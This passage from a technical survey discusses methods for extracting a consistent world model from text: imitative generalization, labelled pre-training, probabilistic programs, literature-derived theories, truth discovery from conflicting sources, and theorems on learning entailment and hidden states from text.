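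People couldn't make all these judgements by hand, so neural networks learn to imitate them. One network predicts how plausible people would find a text, and another predicts which answers they would give while using it. As the search moves on to new texts, people judge some of those too, and the networks train again. The networks only handle cases like the ones they trained on, and people reading $z$ make the step from old data to new questions. Asking a model to explain its predictions is weaker, because the explanation may have played no part in producing them.

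The main weakness is the size of $z$. Barnes points out that everything a vision network knows about images would fill an extremely long text, and that some of it may be hard to put into words. AI assistants could make a huge $z$ easier to use by looking up the relevant passages, or by debating what it implies in front of a human judge. But people must also judge whether $z$ is plausible as a whole, and they can't do this page by page, because a claim on one page may conflict with claims on many others.

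Barnes also considers making $z$ a neural network with notes attached, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". This would be much shorter, but the notes could be wrong. If the snow detector were labelled a husky detector, the network would still fit the photographs, so people would have to catch the error by noticing that the detector took no input from ears, tail or fur.

Barnes calls the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later technical assessment, strongly criticises the method but does not dismiss it.

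### Labels on the training text

Someone who asks a chatbot for a news article from 2030 can't tell whether the result extrapolates from real news, borrows from science fiction or is just meant to please. The forum post *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* attributes this partly to how developers train chatbots, and proposes a more orderly kind of pre-training in which they would label documents with their author, date, topic and kind of source where known. Each training example would consist of some data, a query and an answer. Developers could then use one document to train the model both to infer a date from a text and to write a text for a given date.

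The post also proposes penalising incoherence during training. As an invented example, suppose the model assigns two authors equal probability before seeing a passage. It gives the passage a probability of 0.001 if Author A wrote it and 0.0001 if Author B did. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.91 that A wrote it. If the model gives 0.6 when asked directly, the two probabilities for A conflict, and the penalty would push them closer together. Similarly, queries for someone's "father" and "male parent" should give the same answers, as should queries for their "father's father" and "paternal grandfather".

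Gaps in the labels could mislead the model. If most documents with named authors are academic papers, it may write in an academic style whenever a query names an author. The post suggests estimating the missing labels together with the model's weights. The model also needs training on combinations of labels, because knowing what people wrote in 1950 and what people write about chess isn't enough to predict what they wrote about chess in 1950.

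The post reports no experiments, though other researchers have trained models on text with metadata. A bigger limitation for recovering a world model is that the labels describe where a text came from, not whether its claims are true. A perfectly coherent model could give the brain myth one probability in forum posts and another in textbooks without estimating whether the myth is true. The latent variables in Scientist AI are meant to provide that estimate. A user of the labelled model could ask for the most reliable kind of source, but would still get an imitation of what such sources contain. The post describes its goal as "a microscope into its dataset", which fairly describes what the method could deliver.

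### Sentences as program code

A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, so each run produces one possible situation. Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023), in *From Word Models to World Models*, use a language model only to translate sentences into such a program, and leave the reasoning to the program. In their simplest example, a tug-of-war tournament, a few lines in the programming language Church give each player a strength, drawn from a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 20. Each player also has a laziness between 0 and 1, which is the chance of pulling at half strength in any match. The side that pulls with the greater total strength wins.

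The translator was Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. Wong and colleagues showed it a few examples to copy, including the sentence "John and Mary won against Tom and Sue", which becomes

```
(condition (won-against '(john mary) '(tom sue)))
```

The computer then simulates many tournaments and discards those in which this condition is false. A question becomes a query, which the computer answers by counting outcomes in the remaining tournaments. Given that Josh had beaten Lio, then Alex, then both together, the system gave a newcomer, Gabe, a 23.90 percent chance of beating Josh. If Gabe wins, the system's estimate of Gabe's strength depends on how lazy Josh tends to be. Since every answer comes from the same program and the same conditions, the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to one, apart from sampling error.

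The translation loses whatever the program has no variable for. "Even working as a team" suggests that Lio and Alex cooperated well, but the tug-of-war program has no variable for cooperation. Codex also has to turn vague words into numbers, and it translated "pretty strong" as a strength above 60. The researchers wrote the program in this example themselves, although they sketch how a language model could extend it or write a new one.

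Later work has automated more of this. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) lists systems in which language models write probabilistic models in the programming languages Stan, ProbLog and PyMC. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B write a new program for each story about a sports event. Before writing each program, the language model listed relevant background knowledge and worked out which quantities depended on which. In three experiments, the programs' answers matched human judgements better than the same language model's own answers. They continued to match human judgements when other participants had added unexpected details, such as injuries, to the stories.

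Agreement with people was the right test for a theory of human thinking, but it is weak evidence of truth. The background knowledge comes from a language model, so a misconception the model learned by imitation can become an assumption of the program. Coherence is also limited to a single program, because the method writes a new one each time. Programs about two races may assume different things about the same athlete, and no step compares them.

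*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a small working version of imitative generalization. Each hypothesis is a short English description with a Python program attached. Shorter descriptions get a higher prior, whereas Christiano's method would ask people what they find plausible. The likelihood comes from how well the program fits the data. A language model proposes hypotheses, and the system keeps several and reweights them as data arrive. On 250 puzzles about transforming lists of numbers, the method, using five proposals at a time, predicted human accuracy far better than an older system that searched up to 500,000 programs. It also reproduced people's tendency to settle on "numbers around 30" after seeing 30, 31 and 33, and to stick to it when later examples point to multiples of three.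 Reproducing this error is useful for modeling human psychology but undesirable in a system for finding out what is true.

In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) generated more than 10,000 scenarios with a program for each, and trained two small language models to reproduce the programs' posteriors. Training improved the models' performance on kinds of problem they had not seen and their calibration on outside benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, did worse on these problems than the small Llama model did before the extra training. But the programs' posteriors also served as the correct answers on these problems, so where a program misrepresented its scenario, a model scored higher for reproducing the mistake.

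A separate inference engine may matter less as language models improve. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that current reasoning models generally satisfy the basic laws of probability within a single dialogue. They updated poorly on new evidence when they had to answer without reasoning, and much better when allowed to reason. The coherence result covers only single conversations, so a model's answers may still disagree from one conversation to the next.

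Explicit models can still help over long sequences of events. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, turned the written rules of a new game into a simulator and trained agents in it. The agents won about 79 percent of games, while language models working from text won 11 percent. The agents' practice probably explains part of the gap. A rulebook is also an unusually easy text, because it is complete and its author meant it to be consistent. Alaswad and colleagues note that many different states of the world can produce the same description, so text alone may not determine the model.

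### Theories from a scientific literature

Theorizer, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), already generates theories from real text. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. When asked for theories about a topic, the system retrieves up to 100 papers and draws up a form listing the variables and results relevant to the request. A cheap language model fills in the form for each paper, and a stronger one, GPT-4.1, writes theories from the completed forms. Each theory contains one or more laws, with the conditions under which each should hold and the findings that support it. The system produced 2,856 theories from 13,744 papers, mostly on AI and language processing.

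To test the laws, Jansen and colleagues derived specific predictions from each one and looked for evidence in papers from the following six months. They asked GPT-4.1 for either accurate or novel laws, and compared those it wrote from memory with those it wrote after reading the literature.

| Laws requested | Written from | Share of evidence in favour | Laws with any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Memory | 88% | 45% |
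| Accurate | Literature | 90% | 51% |
| Novel | Memory | 34% | 4% |
| Novel | Literature | 61% | 16% |

Reading papers made little difference to the accuracy of safe laws, which the model could apparently write from memory. It mattered much more for novel laws, though few of those were tested. The scores probably overstate how good the laws are. Journals favour positive results, as Jansen and colleagues acknowledge, and a language model decided which papers counted as support. A cautious law such as "more training data usually helps" would also score well despite being uninformative. In *Theorizer* (2026), its announcement of the system, Ai2 describes the outputs as "hypotheses—not truth" and reports that using the literature costs almost seven times as much as working from memory.

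Theorizer improves each theory by having the language model criticise its own draft, partly for internal consistency. It does this for one theory at a time and does not check whether any two of the 2,856 theories (about four million pairs) contradict each other.

### Where consistency is supposed to come from

In imitative generalization, consistency depends on readers giving a low prior to a text that contradicts itself, which they can do for a page but not for a library. Labelled pre-training relies on penalties, which discourage incoherence in the kinds of query that training includes. Even if the penalties worked perfectly, they would only make beliefs about documents consistent. Probabilistic programs get consistency from the mathematics of inference, which is a firmer basis than readers' judgment, penalties or self-criticism, but only within each program. Theorizer relies on a language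 model's self-criticism for consistency within a theory, and on the hope that theories that fit the evidence will also fit one another. Scientist AI aims at a single posterior that is coherent across all statements, but its network would only approximate that posterior.

*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026) proposes extracting statements from the web into a single large graph, giving each a probability, and using definitions to keep the probabilities consistent. For example, every cup is a container, so "this is a container" must be at least as probable as "this is a cup". If the system gave 0.6 to the first and 0.9 to the second, software would move them to the nearest consistent values, which are 0.75 for both under Euclidean distance. Nobody has built such a graph, and exact inference over a large one is intractable.

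The starting probabilities would come from the extraction software's confidence, which depends more on how clearly a page states a claim than on whether the claim is true. A plainly worded myth could therefore start with a high probability. Making the numbers consistent can also make the better estimate worse, which happens in the example if the object really is a cup and both numbers move to 0.75.

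## Inferring what is true from sources that disagree

Any system that recovers facts from text has to decide how much to trust each writer. The proposed graph of web statements leaves this step out, while Scientist AI's Predictor would have to learn to do it. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1970s. Database researchers call it truth discovery and have worked on it for web sources.

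### Weighing sources and counting copies

Suppose a claim X is either true or false, and a source of accuracy $a$ gets such claims right with probability $a$. If sources err independently, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of X by $a/(1-a)$ for every source that asserts it, and divides them by the same factor for every source that denies it. Let three sources of accuracy 0.6 assert X and one source of accuracy 0.95 deny it. If the odds start out even, they become

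$$\frac{(0.6/0.4)^3}{0.95/0.05} = \frac{1.5^3}{19} \approx 0.18,$$

which is a probability of about 0.15, although the majority says X. It would take eight sources of accuracy 0.6 to outweigh the one good source.

Now suppose that only one of the weaker sources asserts X, but thirty websites repeat its claim. If we count them as thirty independent sources, the odds are $1.5^{30}/19$, or about 10,000 to 1, and the probability of X is about 0.9999. If we count them as one source, the odds are $1.5/19$ and the probability is about 0.07. The pre-training loss includes all thirty copies, and we would need training experiments to find out whether language models learn to discount them anyway.

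The calculation therefore needs to know how accurate each source is and who copied from whom. Web pages rarely supply either.

### Estimating truth and reliability together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates without knowing the right answers. They applied the method to patient records, where different observers may record different answers about the same patient. The method computes how probable each answer is from a guess at the observers' error rates. It then re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities, counting an answer with probability 0.8 as eight tenths of a correct answer. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

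As an example of the loop, suppose that sources A, B and C answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. All three agree on six questions, C disagrees with the other two on three, and B disagrees on one. We start by giving every source an accuracy of 0.8. A unanimous answer then has a 0.985 probability of being correct, and an answer with two votes out of three has a probability of 0.8. Averaging these probabilities over each source's ten answers gives new accuracies of 0.91 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.73 for C. In the next round, the probability of the majority answer rises to 0.96 where C dissents, but only to 0.83 where B dissents, because B now carries more weight than C.

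If the loop keeps running on these ten questions, A's estimated accuracy climbs towards 1, even though nobody has checked any of A's answers. This happens because A has never been outvoted and there is so little data. More questions would help, as would a prior that makes extreme accuracies unlikely.

A single reliability score per source is often too crude. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which three websites list the cast of a Harry Potter film. IMDB lists Daniel Radcliffe, Emma Watson and Rupert Grint, while Netflix lists only Radcliffe. An invented site, BadSource.com, lists Radcliffe, Watson and Johnny Depp, who wasn't in the film. Grint and Depp have one vote each, so no voting threshold can accept Grint and reject Depp.

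But the sites fail in different ways. Netflix leaves people out but never adds a wrong name, so Grint's absence from its list means little. IMDB's list is complete, so Depp's absence from it counts heavily against him. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Truth Model estimates two rates for each source, one for including true facts and one for leaving out false ones, and treats the truth of each fact as a latent variable. They applied it to 48,153 claims from 879 online booksellers about who wrote which books. On the 100 books whose authors people had checked by hand, one version of the model was 99.5 percent accurate.

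### The loop at web scale

Google researchers ran a similar loop on much of the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015). They began with 2.8 billion simple statements, such as one giving a person's nationality, that sixteen programs had extracted from more than two billion pages. The programs made far more mistakes than the pages did, so the researchers' model jointly estimates what each page actually says, which statements are true, and how accurate each page is.

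Their illustration concerns Barack Obama's nationality. Five extraction programs read eight pages and returned "USA" twelve times and "Kenya" twelve times. Once the model takes the reliability of each program into account, it concludes that four pages say USA, two say Kenya, and two say nothing on the matter. Suppose each page is right with probability 0.6 and there are $n = 10$ possible wrong answers. A page then multiplies the odds of its answer by

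$$\frac{nA}{1-A} = \frac{10 \times 0.6}{0.4} = 15,$$

where $A$ is its accuracy. Four pages against two give "USA" a probability of 0.995.

For a yes-or-no claim, the same accuracy gave a factor of only 1.5. The factor here is ten times as large because pages that err independently would seldom name the same wrong country. Assuming independence is reasonable for accidental mistakes, but not for rumours such as "Kenya".

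The model scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites for trustworthiness, and 52 percent of the websites scored above 0.8. The scores were almost unrelated to PageRank, Google's measure of how prominent a page is in the web's network of links. Of fifteen popular gossip sites, fourteen had a PageRank in the top 15 percent, but all fifteen were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. The researchers inspected 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Most of the other 15 sites failed because their facts were trivial, for example that a Hindi film is in Hindi.

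This is good evidence that the loop can find something other than popularity. It is weaker evidence that the loop works on contested questions, because the method covers only facts that fit a fixed template, and few websites have a motive to mislead readers about facts such as a film's language.

### Detecting copies

Knowledge-Based Trust treats sources as independent, because detecting copies among billions of pages was still an open problem. But false reports spread by copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives the examples of a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time.

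Shared mistakes are evidence that one source copied from another. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava note in *Integrating Conflicting Data* that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources often agree on the truth but seldom on a particular falsehood. Suppose each source is wrong 20 percent of the time, there are ten equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies 80 percent of its entries. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability $0.2^2/10 = 0.004$. If one copies from the other, the probability is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.004 \approx 0.161$. Each shared error multiplies the odds of copying by about 40, compared with 1.2 for each shared right answer.

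The method has to know which answers are wrong before it can detect copying, and it has to detect copying before it can tell which answers are wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore add copying to the loop. In their example, five sources state where five computer scientists work, and S4 and S5 have copied from S3 with some changes. A majority vote gets three of the five scientists wrong. The loop starts with an accuracy of 0.8 for every source and runs for eleven rounds:

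| Source | Right answers out of 5 | Estimate after round 1 | After round 4 | After round 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| S2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| S3 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| S4 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| S5 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The final estimates are close to the true accuracies. For one scientist, three sources agree on a wrong employer and only S1 gives the right one, but the algorithm picks S1's answer from the fourth round on.

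Copy detection succeeds because the copiers share several distinctive errors. Thirty sites that share only one false claim provide much less evidence of copying. Dong and colleagues also note that a very common false answer tends to get a high probability of being true, so sharing it no longer suggests copying.

### Swapping true and false

Take A, B and C again, with accuracies of 0.91, 0.85 and 0.73. Now reverse the supposed truth about every question, and change the accuracies to 0.09, 0.15 and 0.27. The sources' answers are exactly as probable as they were before. To see why, let $t_j$ be the truth about question $j$, either 1 or 0, and let $c_{ij}$ be the answer of source $i$. The likelihood of all the answers is

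$$\prod_{i,j} a_i^{[c_{ij} = t_j]}\,(1-a_i)^{[c_{ij} \neq t_j]},$$

where a square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Replacing every $t_j$ by $1-t_j$ turns each match into a mismatch. Replacing every $a_i$ by $1-a_i$ makes up for this exactly, so the product stays the same. If true and false are equally likely beforehand and nothing favours high accuracies, the truth is not identifiable from the claims, however many there are.

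Truth-discovery methods usually work without verified answers, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) explains, so they need an assumption to choose between a solution and its reverse. Starting every source at a reliability of 0.8 assumes that sources are mostly right. Zhao and colleagues use a prior under which sources seldom assert falsehoods, and warn that without it the model "could flip every truth while still achieving high likelihood". The assumption is safe when the question is who wrote a book. On a subject where most writers are wrong, it would lead the method to the reversed solution.

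A few verified facts, or anchors, can replace the assumption. Suppose someone checks one question on which A, B and C agree and finds that they are right. The probability of this is $0.91 \times 0.85 \times 0.73 \approx 0.56$ under the original solution and $0.09 \times 0.15 \times 0.27 \approx 0.004$ under the reversed one, so a single fact favours the original solution by about 155 to 1. If all three sources had an accuracy of only 0.6, it would take four such facts for the odds to pass 100 to 1. The verified facts in contextualized data could serve as anchors for Scientist AI.

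Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, prove more general results about datasets in which only some points are genuine and an adversary may have chosen the rest. If half the points are fake, they can form a mirror image of the genuine half, and no method can determine which half is real. An algorithm can still produce a short list of answers that includes a nearly correct one. Choosing among $m$ candidates takes on the order of $\log m$ verified points, so doubling the list adds only a constant number of checks. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) gives guarantees for learning simple threshold rules with some verified data, even when most labelers are adversaries. However, the final answer can be no better than the best one on the list, and *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced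 only lists of rough estimates.

Charikar and colleagues require the verified points to come from the same distribution as the genuine data. This matters for text because a writer may be reliable about chemistry but very unreliable about politics. If each source has a separate accuracy for each subject, the model can reverse true and false in one subject while getting all the others right. Every subject then needs its own verified points, unless the model assumes that reliability in one subject carries over to others.

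Dong and colleagues at Google tested the effect of anchors by setting the initial accuracies from Freebase, a large database of facts, instead of using a default. The average squared error of their main model's probabilities fell from 0.105 to 0.054, and calibration improved greatly. But Freebase also supplied more than half of the labels they used to score the results, so part of the gain may be circular.

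### Errors that every source shares

Anchors show which sources are generally reliable, but they do not expose a mistake that every source makes. If ten sources of accuracy 0.8 repeat the same myth, the odds are $4^{10}$, or about a million to one, in its favor, and no source disagrees to lower them. Verified facts about other matters can even increase confidence in the myth. If each source is right on 95 of 100 such facts, its estimated accuracy rises to 0.95, and the odds in favor of the myth rise to $19^{10}$, or about six trillion to one.

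When ten sources repeat a myth from a common origin, treating them as independent counts one mistake ten times. Copy detection looks for shared errors, so it helps little when the myth is the only error the sources have in common.

Checking a random sample of claims on which all sources agree would show how often such claims are false. If six out of 200 turned out to be false, a system should give a typical unanimous claim a probability of about 0.97, however many sources repeat it. Identifying which of the unchecked claims are false would take evidence independent of those sources, such as a measurement.

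### How often real text contradicts itself

Disagreement between sources is often the only sign that one of them is wrong. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues measured how common such disagreement is within the English Wikipedia (*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, 2025). They drew 700 short, self-contained facts at random from a November 1, 2024 copy. For each fact, an agent built on a language model searched the rest of Wikipedia for evidence against it. The agent flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed that 23 of them, or 3.3 percent of the sample, contradicted something elsewhere in Wikipedia. The 99 percent confidence interval is 1.6 to 5.0 percent, which corresponds to between 38 million and 122 million facts across the English Wikipedia. The true rate could be higher because the agent may have missed some contradictions.

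Many contradictions are slips. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer said that his colleague Lúcio Costa was 29 in 1936, but Costa's own article gave a birth date that would have made him 34. Semnani and colleagues collected 331 contradictions from prominent articles. About 55 percent concerned numbers, and in 23 percent the numbers differed by just one, often in a date. Weighing sources should work well on such errors, because independent slips rarely coincide.

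The reported inconsistency in Wikipedia is higher for history (17.7 percent) than for mathematics (5.6 percent). These figures may be each subject's share of the inconsistencies, in which case they partly reflect how much Wikipedia contains on each subject. They can't be rates of confirmed contradiction, because even the mathematics figure is above the overall rate of 3.3 percent.

The agent sometimes wrongly flagged pairs such as "Alice believes Earth is flat" and "Bob believes Earth is round" as conflicting. Contextualization depends on keeping reports of what people believe separate from claims about the Earth.

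Newer measurements give higher figures but count different things. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) compares answers from Wikipedia's tables with answers from Wikidata, its companion database. Of the comparable answers, 61.4 percent did not fully match. This total includes 22.7 percent where one side was only more detailed or more up to date. The other 38.7 percent include both real conflicts and mistakes by the language model that translated the questions into database queries. The total was 68.4 percent when a much smaller model did the translation, so faulty queries probably still account for some of the mismatches.

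Even a single document may contradict itself. *Privacy Washing* (2026) found contradictions within 12.2 percent of the company privacy policies in one collection and 36.5 percent in another. Both figures are lower bounds, and they are rates per document rather than per fact. The two collections were processed differently, so the gap between the figures means little.

Sources also disagree across languages and on facts that should be easy to check. In *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables*, Cappa, Kong and colleagues (2025) found that the Chinese Wikipedia put the death rate on K2 at 29.5 percent and the Italian one at 26.5 percent, though their pilot study doesn't report an overall rate of inconsistency. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) found much inconsistency between websites, even in stock and flight data. None of these studies covers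 the mixture of web pages, forum posts and books that a language model trains on.

A contradiction rate also differs from an error rate, because two articles that share a mistake agree with each other, and a false statement that appears only once may have nothing to conflict with. This affects the supply of anchors, since Wikipedia is an obvious source of verified facts. Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia also contains evidence against 7.3 percent of the claims that FEVEROUS, a fact-checking benchmark, labels as supported by Wikipedia. Errors at that rate would hardly matter for ruling out the swap of true and false, because a few good anchors give such strong odds against it. The same errors would do far more damage in a design that gives every verified fact a probability of 1.

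## What can be proved about recovering meaning and facts from text alone

Truth-discovery methods start from claims already in a standard form, so software can easily tell when two sources disagree. With ordinary text, a system must first work out that "the compound dissolves" and "the compound is insoluble" can't both be true. Several theorems concern how many such relations of meaning, and how many facts, a learner could recover from text alone. All of them idealise the writers, the learner or both, so their assumptions need as much attention as their conclusions.

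### The octopus and the compiler

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, they define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and the training text contains only the expressions. In their best-known thought experiment, an octopus that has never been on land taps a deep-sea cable carrying messages between two people. Bender and Koller thought the octopus could not learn to take over one speaker's part from the messages alone. They similarly argued that a system given program code but never shown any of it running would struggle to learn a compiler's job, because the code doesn't show how to turn it into outputs.

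One reply is that code often does contain such information. Programmers write tests such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`, and these tests usually pass. Similarly, people tend to write sentences like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" when they are true. Potts, Icard and colleagues conclude in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that scepticism about whether future models could understand language may be premature, though they don't think it obvious that such models could.

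Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the reply about tests into a mathematical question. Their learner can query an oracle about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is more help than any real body of code would give. The learner must produce a representation of each expression after a finite number of queries. A program without access to the oracle must then use these representations to determine whether two expressions have the same value in every context.

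The learner can always succeed if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. The proof gives a procedure in which the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries whether each one equals the expression, and records the position of the first that does. "2+6" and "4+4" both get the position of "8", so the program can identify them as equal.

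This fails when values depend on context, as they do for variables in programs and pronouns in English. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages that differ only in a secret number $M$. Each contains a function that returns "true" if $n < M$, where the context supplies $n$. $M$ may be infinite, in which case the function always returns "true". Suppose the learner asks about $n = 10$, 1,000 and 1,000,000 and gets "true" each time. $M$ could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001, which would make the answer "false" for every $n$ above a million. However many questions the learner asks, a finite $M$ just above the largest $n$ it tried would give the same answers as an infinite $M$.

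The result is a weaker objection to learning from text than the paper's title suggests. Someone who could run the programs would face the same uncertainty after any finite number of runs, so the obstacle is finite evidence, not a lack of contact with the world. The definition of success also allows no errors, however large $n$ becomes. Merrill and colleagues point out that if $n$ has an upper limit, the learner can find $M$ by repeatedly halving the range. For a limit of a million, about twenty questions are enough. They prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder than code.

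### Entailment from the probabilities of sentences

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) reached a more hopeful result in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They argue that a language model with perfect probabilities would already contain the information about which sentences entail which others. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible state of the world in which the first is true, and coherence depends on recognising such relations.

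Their simplest writers choose at random among the things they can truthfully say, and stopping is always one of the options. Let $x$ be "I have two cats" and $y$ be "I have a cat". Suppose that a third of writers have no cats, a third have one and a third have two. Writers without cats can only stop, those with one cat have two options, and those with two cats have three. The probabilities that a text begins with $x$ followed by $y$, or with $x$ twice, are

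$$p(xy) = \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac{1}{27}, \qquad p(xx) = \tfrac{1}{27}.$$

For such writers, the two are equal exactly when $x$ entails $y$. In the other direction,

$$p(yx) = \tfrac{1}{27} \approx 0.04, \qquad p(yy) = \tfrac13\left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac19\right) \approx 0.12.$$

The gap comes from people with one cat, who can repeat "I have a cat" but can't truthfully add that they have two. Likewise, in the general proof, every state of the world in which $x$ is true and $y$ is false adds to $p(xx)$ but not to $p(xy)$, so the two are equal only if no such state exists.

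Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers try to be informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill and colleagues therefore define a Gricean writer, who has beliefs $w$ and, having written $x$, continues with $y$ with probability

$$p(y \mid x, w) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, I(y \mid x; w) - c(y)\big).$$

$I$ is the information $y$ gives a reader who has already read $x$, $c(y)$ is the cost of writing $y$, such as its length, and $\alpha$ is the weight the writer puts on informing the reader. The test for whether $x$ entails $y$ becomes

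$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})},$$

where "end" marks the end of the text. Each side compares adding $y$ with stopping. "I have a cat" adds no information after "I have two cats", and none after "I have a cat" either. In both cases only the cost counts against writing it, and if the cost makes it fifty times less likely than stopping, both ratios are 0.02.

An erratum later weakened this version. The ratios can also be equal when $y$ nearly contradicts $x$. States in which $y$ is false lower the left-hand ratio, while states in which $y$ is true and informative raise it, and the effects may cancel.

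The theorem also requires accurate probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimate that obtaining them by counting sentences in a corpus would take about $10^{10}$ training sentences for four-word sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had, and about $10^{17}$ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of text it has never seen, but the test depends on $p(yy)$, the probability of the sentence $y$ appearing twice in a row. People rarely repeat a sentence this way, so training does little to make that estimate accurate. In an artificial language with three possible states of the world, even a simple model that uses only the two preceding words distinguished entailed pairs from others better than chance.

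Other kinds of writers would need different tests. Merrill and colleagues prove that a test exists whenever any two assignments of meaning that disagree about entailment would also produce different text probabilities. This identifiability condition is weak, because what people mean surely affects what they write. But the proof doesn't provide the test or guarantee that a computer could carry it out.

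Bender and Koller could accept all this and still deny that it amounts to meaning, because entailment relates sentences to other sentences, not to the things they describe. This objection matters less for extracting a world model, because people who read "the compound dissolves in water, 0.95" already know what water is and can connect the sentence to the world themselves.

### The test on real models

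Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to GPT-2, Llama 2 and several other models. They took sentence pairs with known entailment labels and scored each pair by subtracting the logarithm of the right-hand ratio from the logarithm of the left-hand ratio. According to the theory, entailed pairs should score about zero and other pairs higher. On four broad collections of pairs, the scores separated the two groups better than chance, but entailed pairs scored higher. This reversal was clearer in models that predicted text better. Where entailment depended on "and" or "or", the scores followed the theory.

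People evidently repeat themselves more than Gricean writers do. Merrill and colleagues searched six-sentence passages from books, Wikipedia, news and other sources for cases in which the first five sentences entailed the sixth. After they removed mistakes by hand, the share of such passages ranged from 0.24 percent in Wikipedia to 1.88 percent in one news collection. They roughly estimated that Gricean writers would produce an entailed sentence less than once in ten thousand. About 44 percent of the cases they found were repetitions, such as a restaurant reviewer's complaint about the fruit in a beer: "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36 percent were summaries or conclusions.

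The reversal might have occurred because writers repeat themselves in case readers miss something. If so, stating the first sentence several times before applying the test should have restored the original direction, but it didn't. Merrill and colleagues favour the explanation that writers often state a conclusion straight after the sentences that entail it, because those premises make it easier to take in. The researchers present this as preliminary, since it does not predict why "and" and "or" behave differently. Errors in the models' probabilities could also have caused the reversal.

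Text therefore carries information about entailment, but the theory predicted the wrong sign, and finding this error required labelled pairs. Truth discovery could similarly swap true and false.

### Tracking hidden states

A good predictor must also keep track of circumstances that a text never mentions. Take an invented diary in which every entry is either "sun" or "rain". The weather is always in a dry spell or a wet spell, and each spell continues to the next day with probability 0.9. The diary says "sun" on 80 percent of days in a dry spell and 20 percent in a wet one. Let $\eta$ be a row of two numbers, the probabilities that today belongs to a dry or a wet spell. After an entry $x$, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities for tomorrow as

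$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a day in state $i$ produces $x$ and is followed by a day in state $j$. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Starting from 0.5, one "sun" raises the probability of a dry spell to 0.74, and a second raises it to 0.84. The probability of a dry spell is 0.43 after "sun, rain" and 0.57 after "rain, sun", so the chance that the next entry is "sun" is 0.46 after the first diary and 0.54 after the second. Counting sunny days would miss this difference because both diaries contain one. To predict as well as possible, a system needs the posterior over the hidden states or something equivalent.

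The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose two pasts imply different futures, but the predictor treats them alike. Even if both pasts give the same probabilities for the very next token, the correct probabilities will differ at some later token, and by then the predictor will no longer have the information to tell the pasts apart.

The result applies directly to recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past forward. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can use the whole context at every step and may not need a summary. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that perfect prediction guarantees an informative internal state only if every prediction has to pass through that state. If the predictor also has access to the history, the state could be a constant and the predictions would still be perfect. So only experiments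 can show whether transformers represent the posterior.

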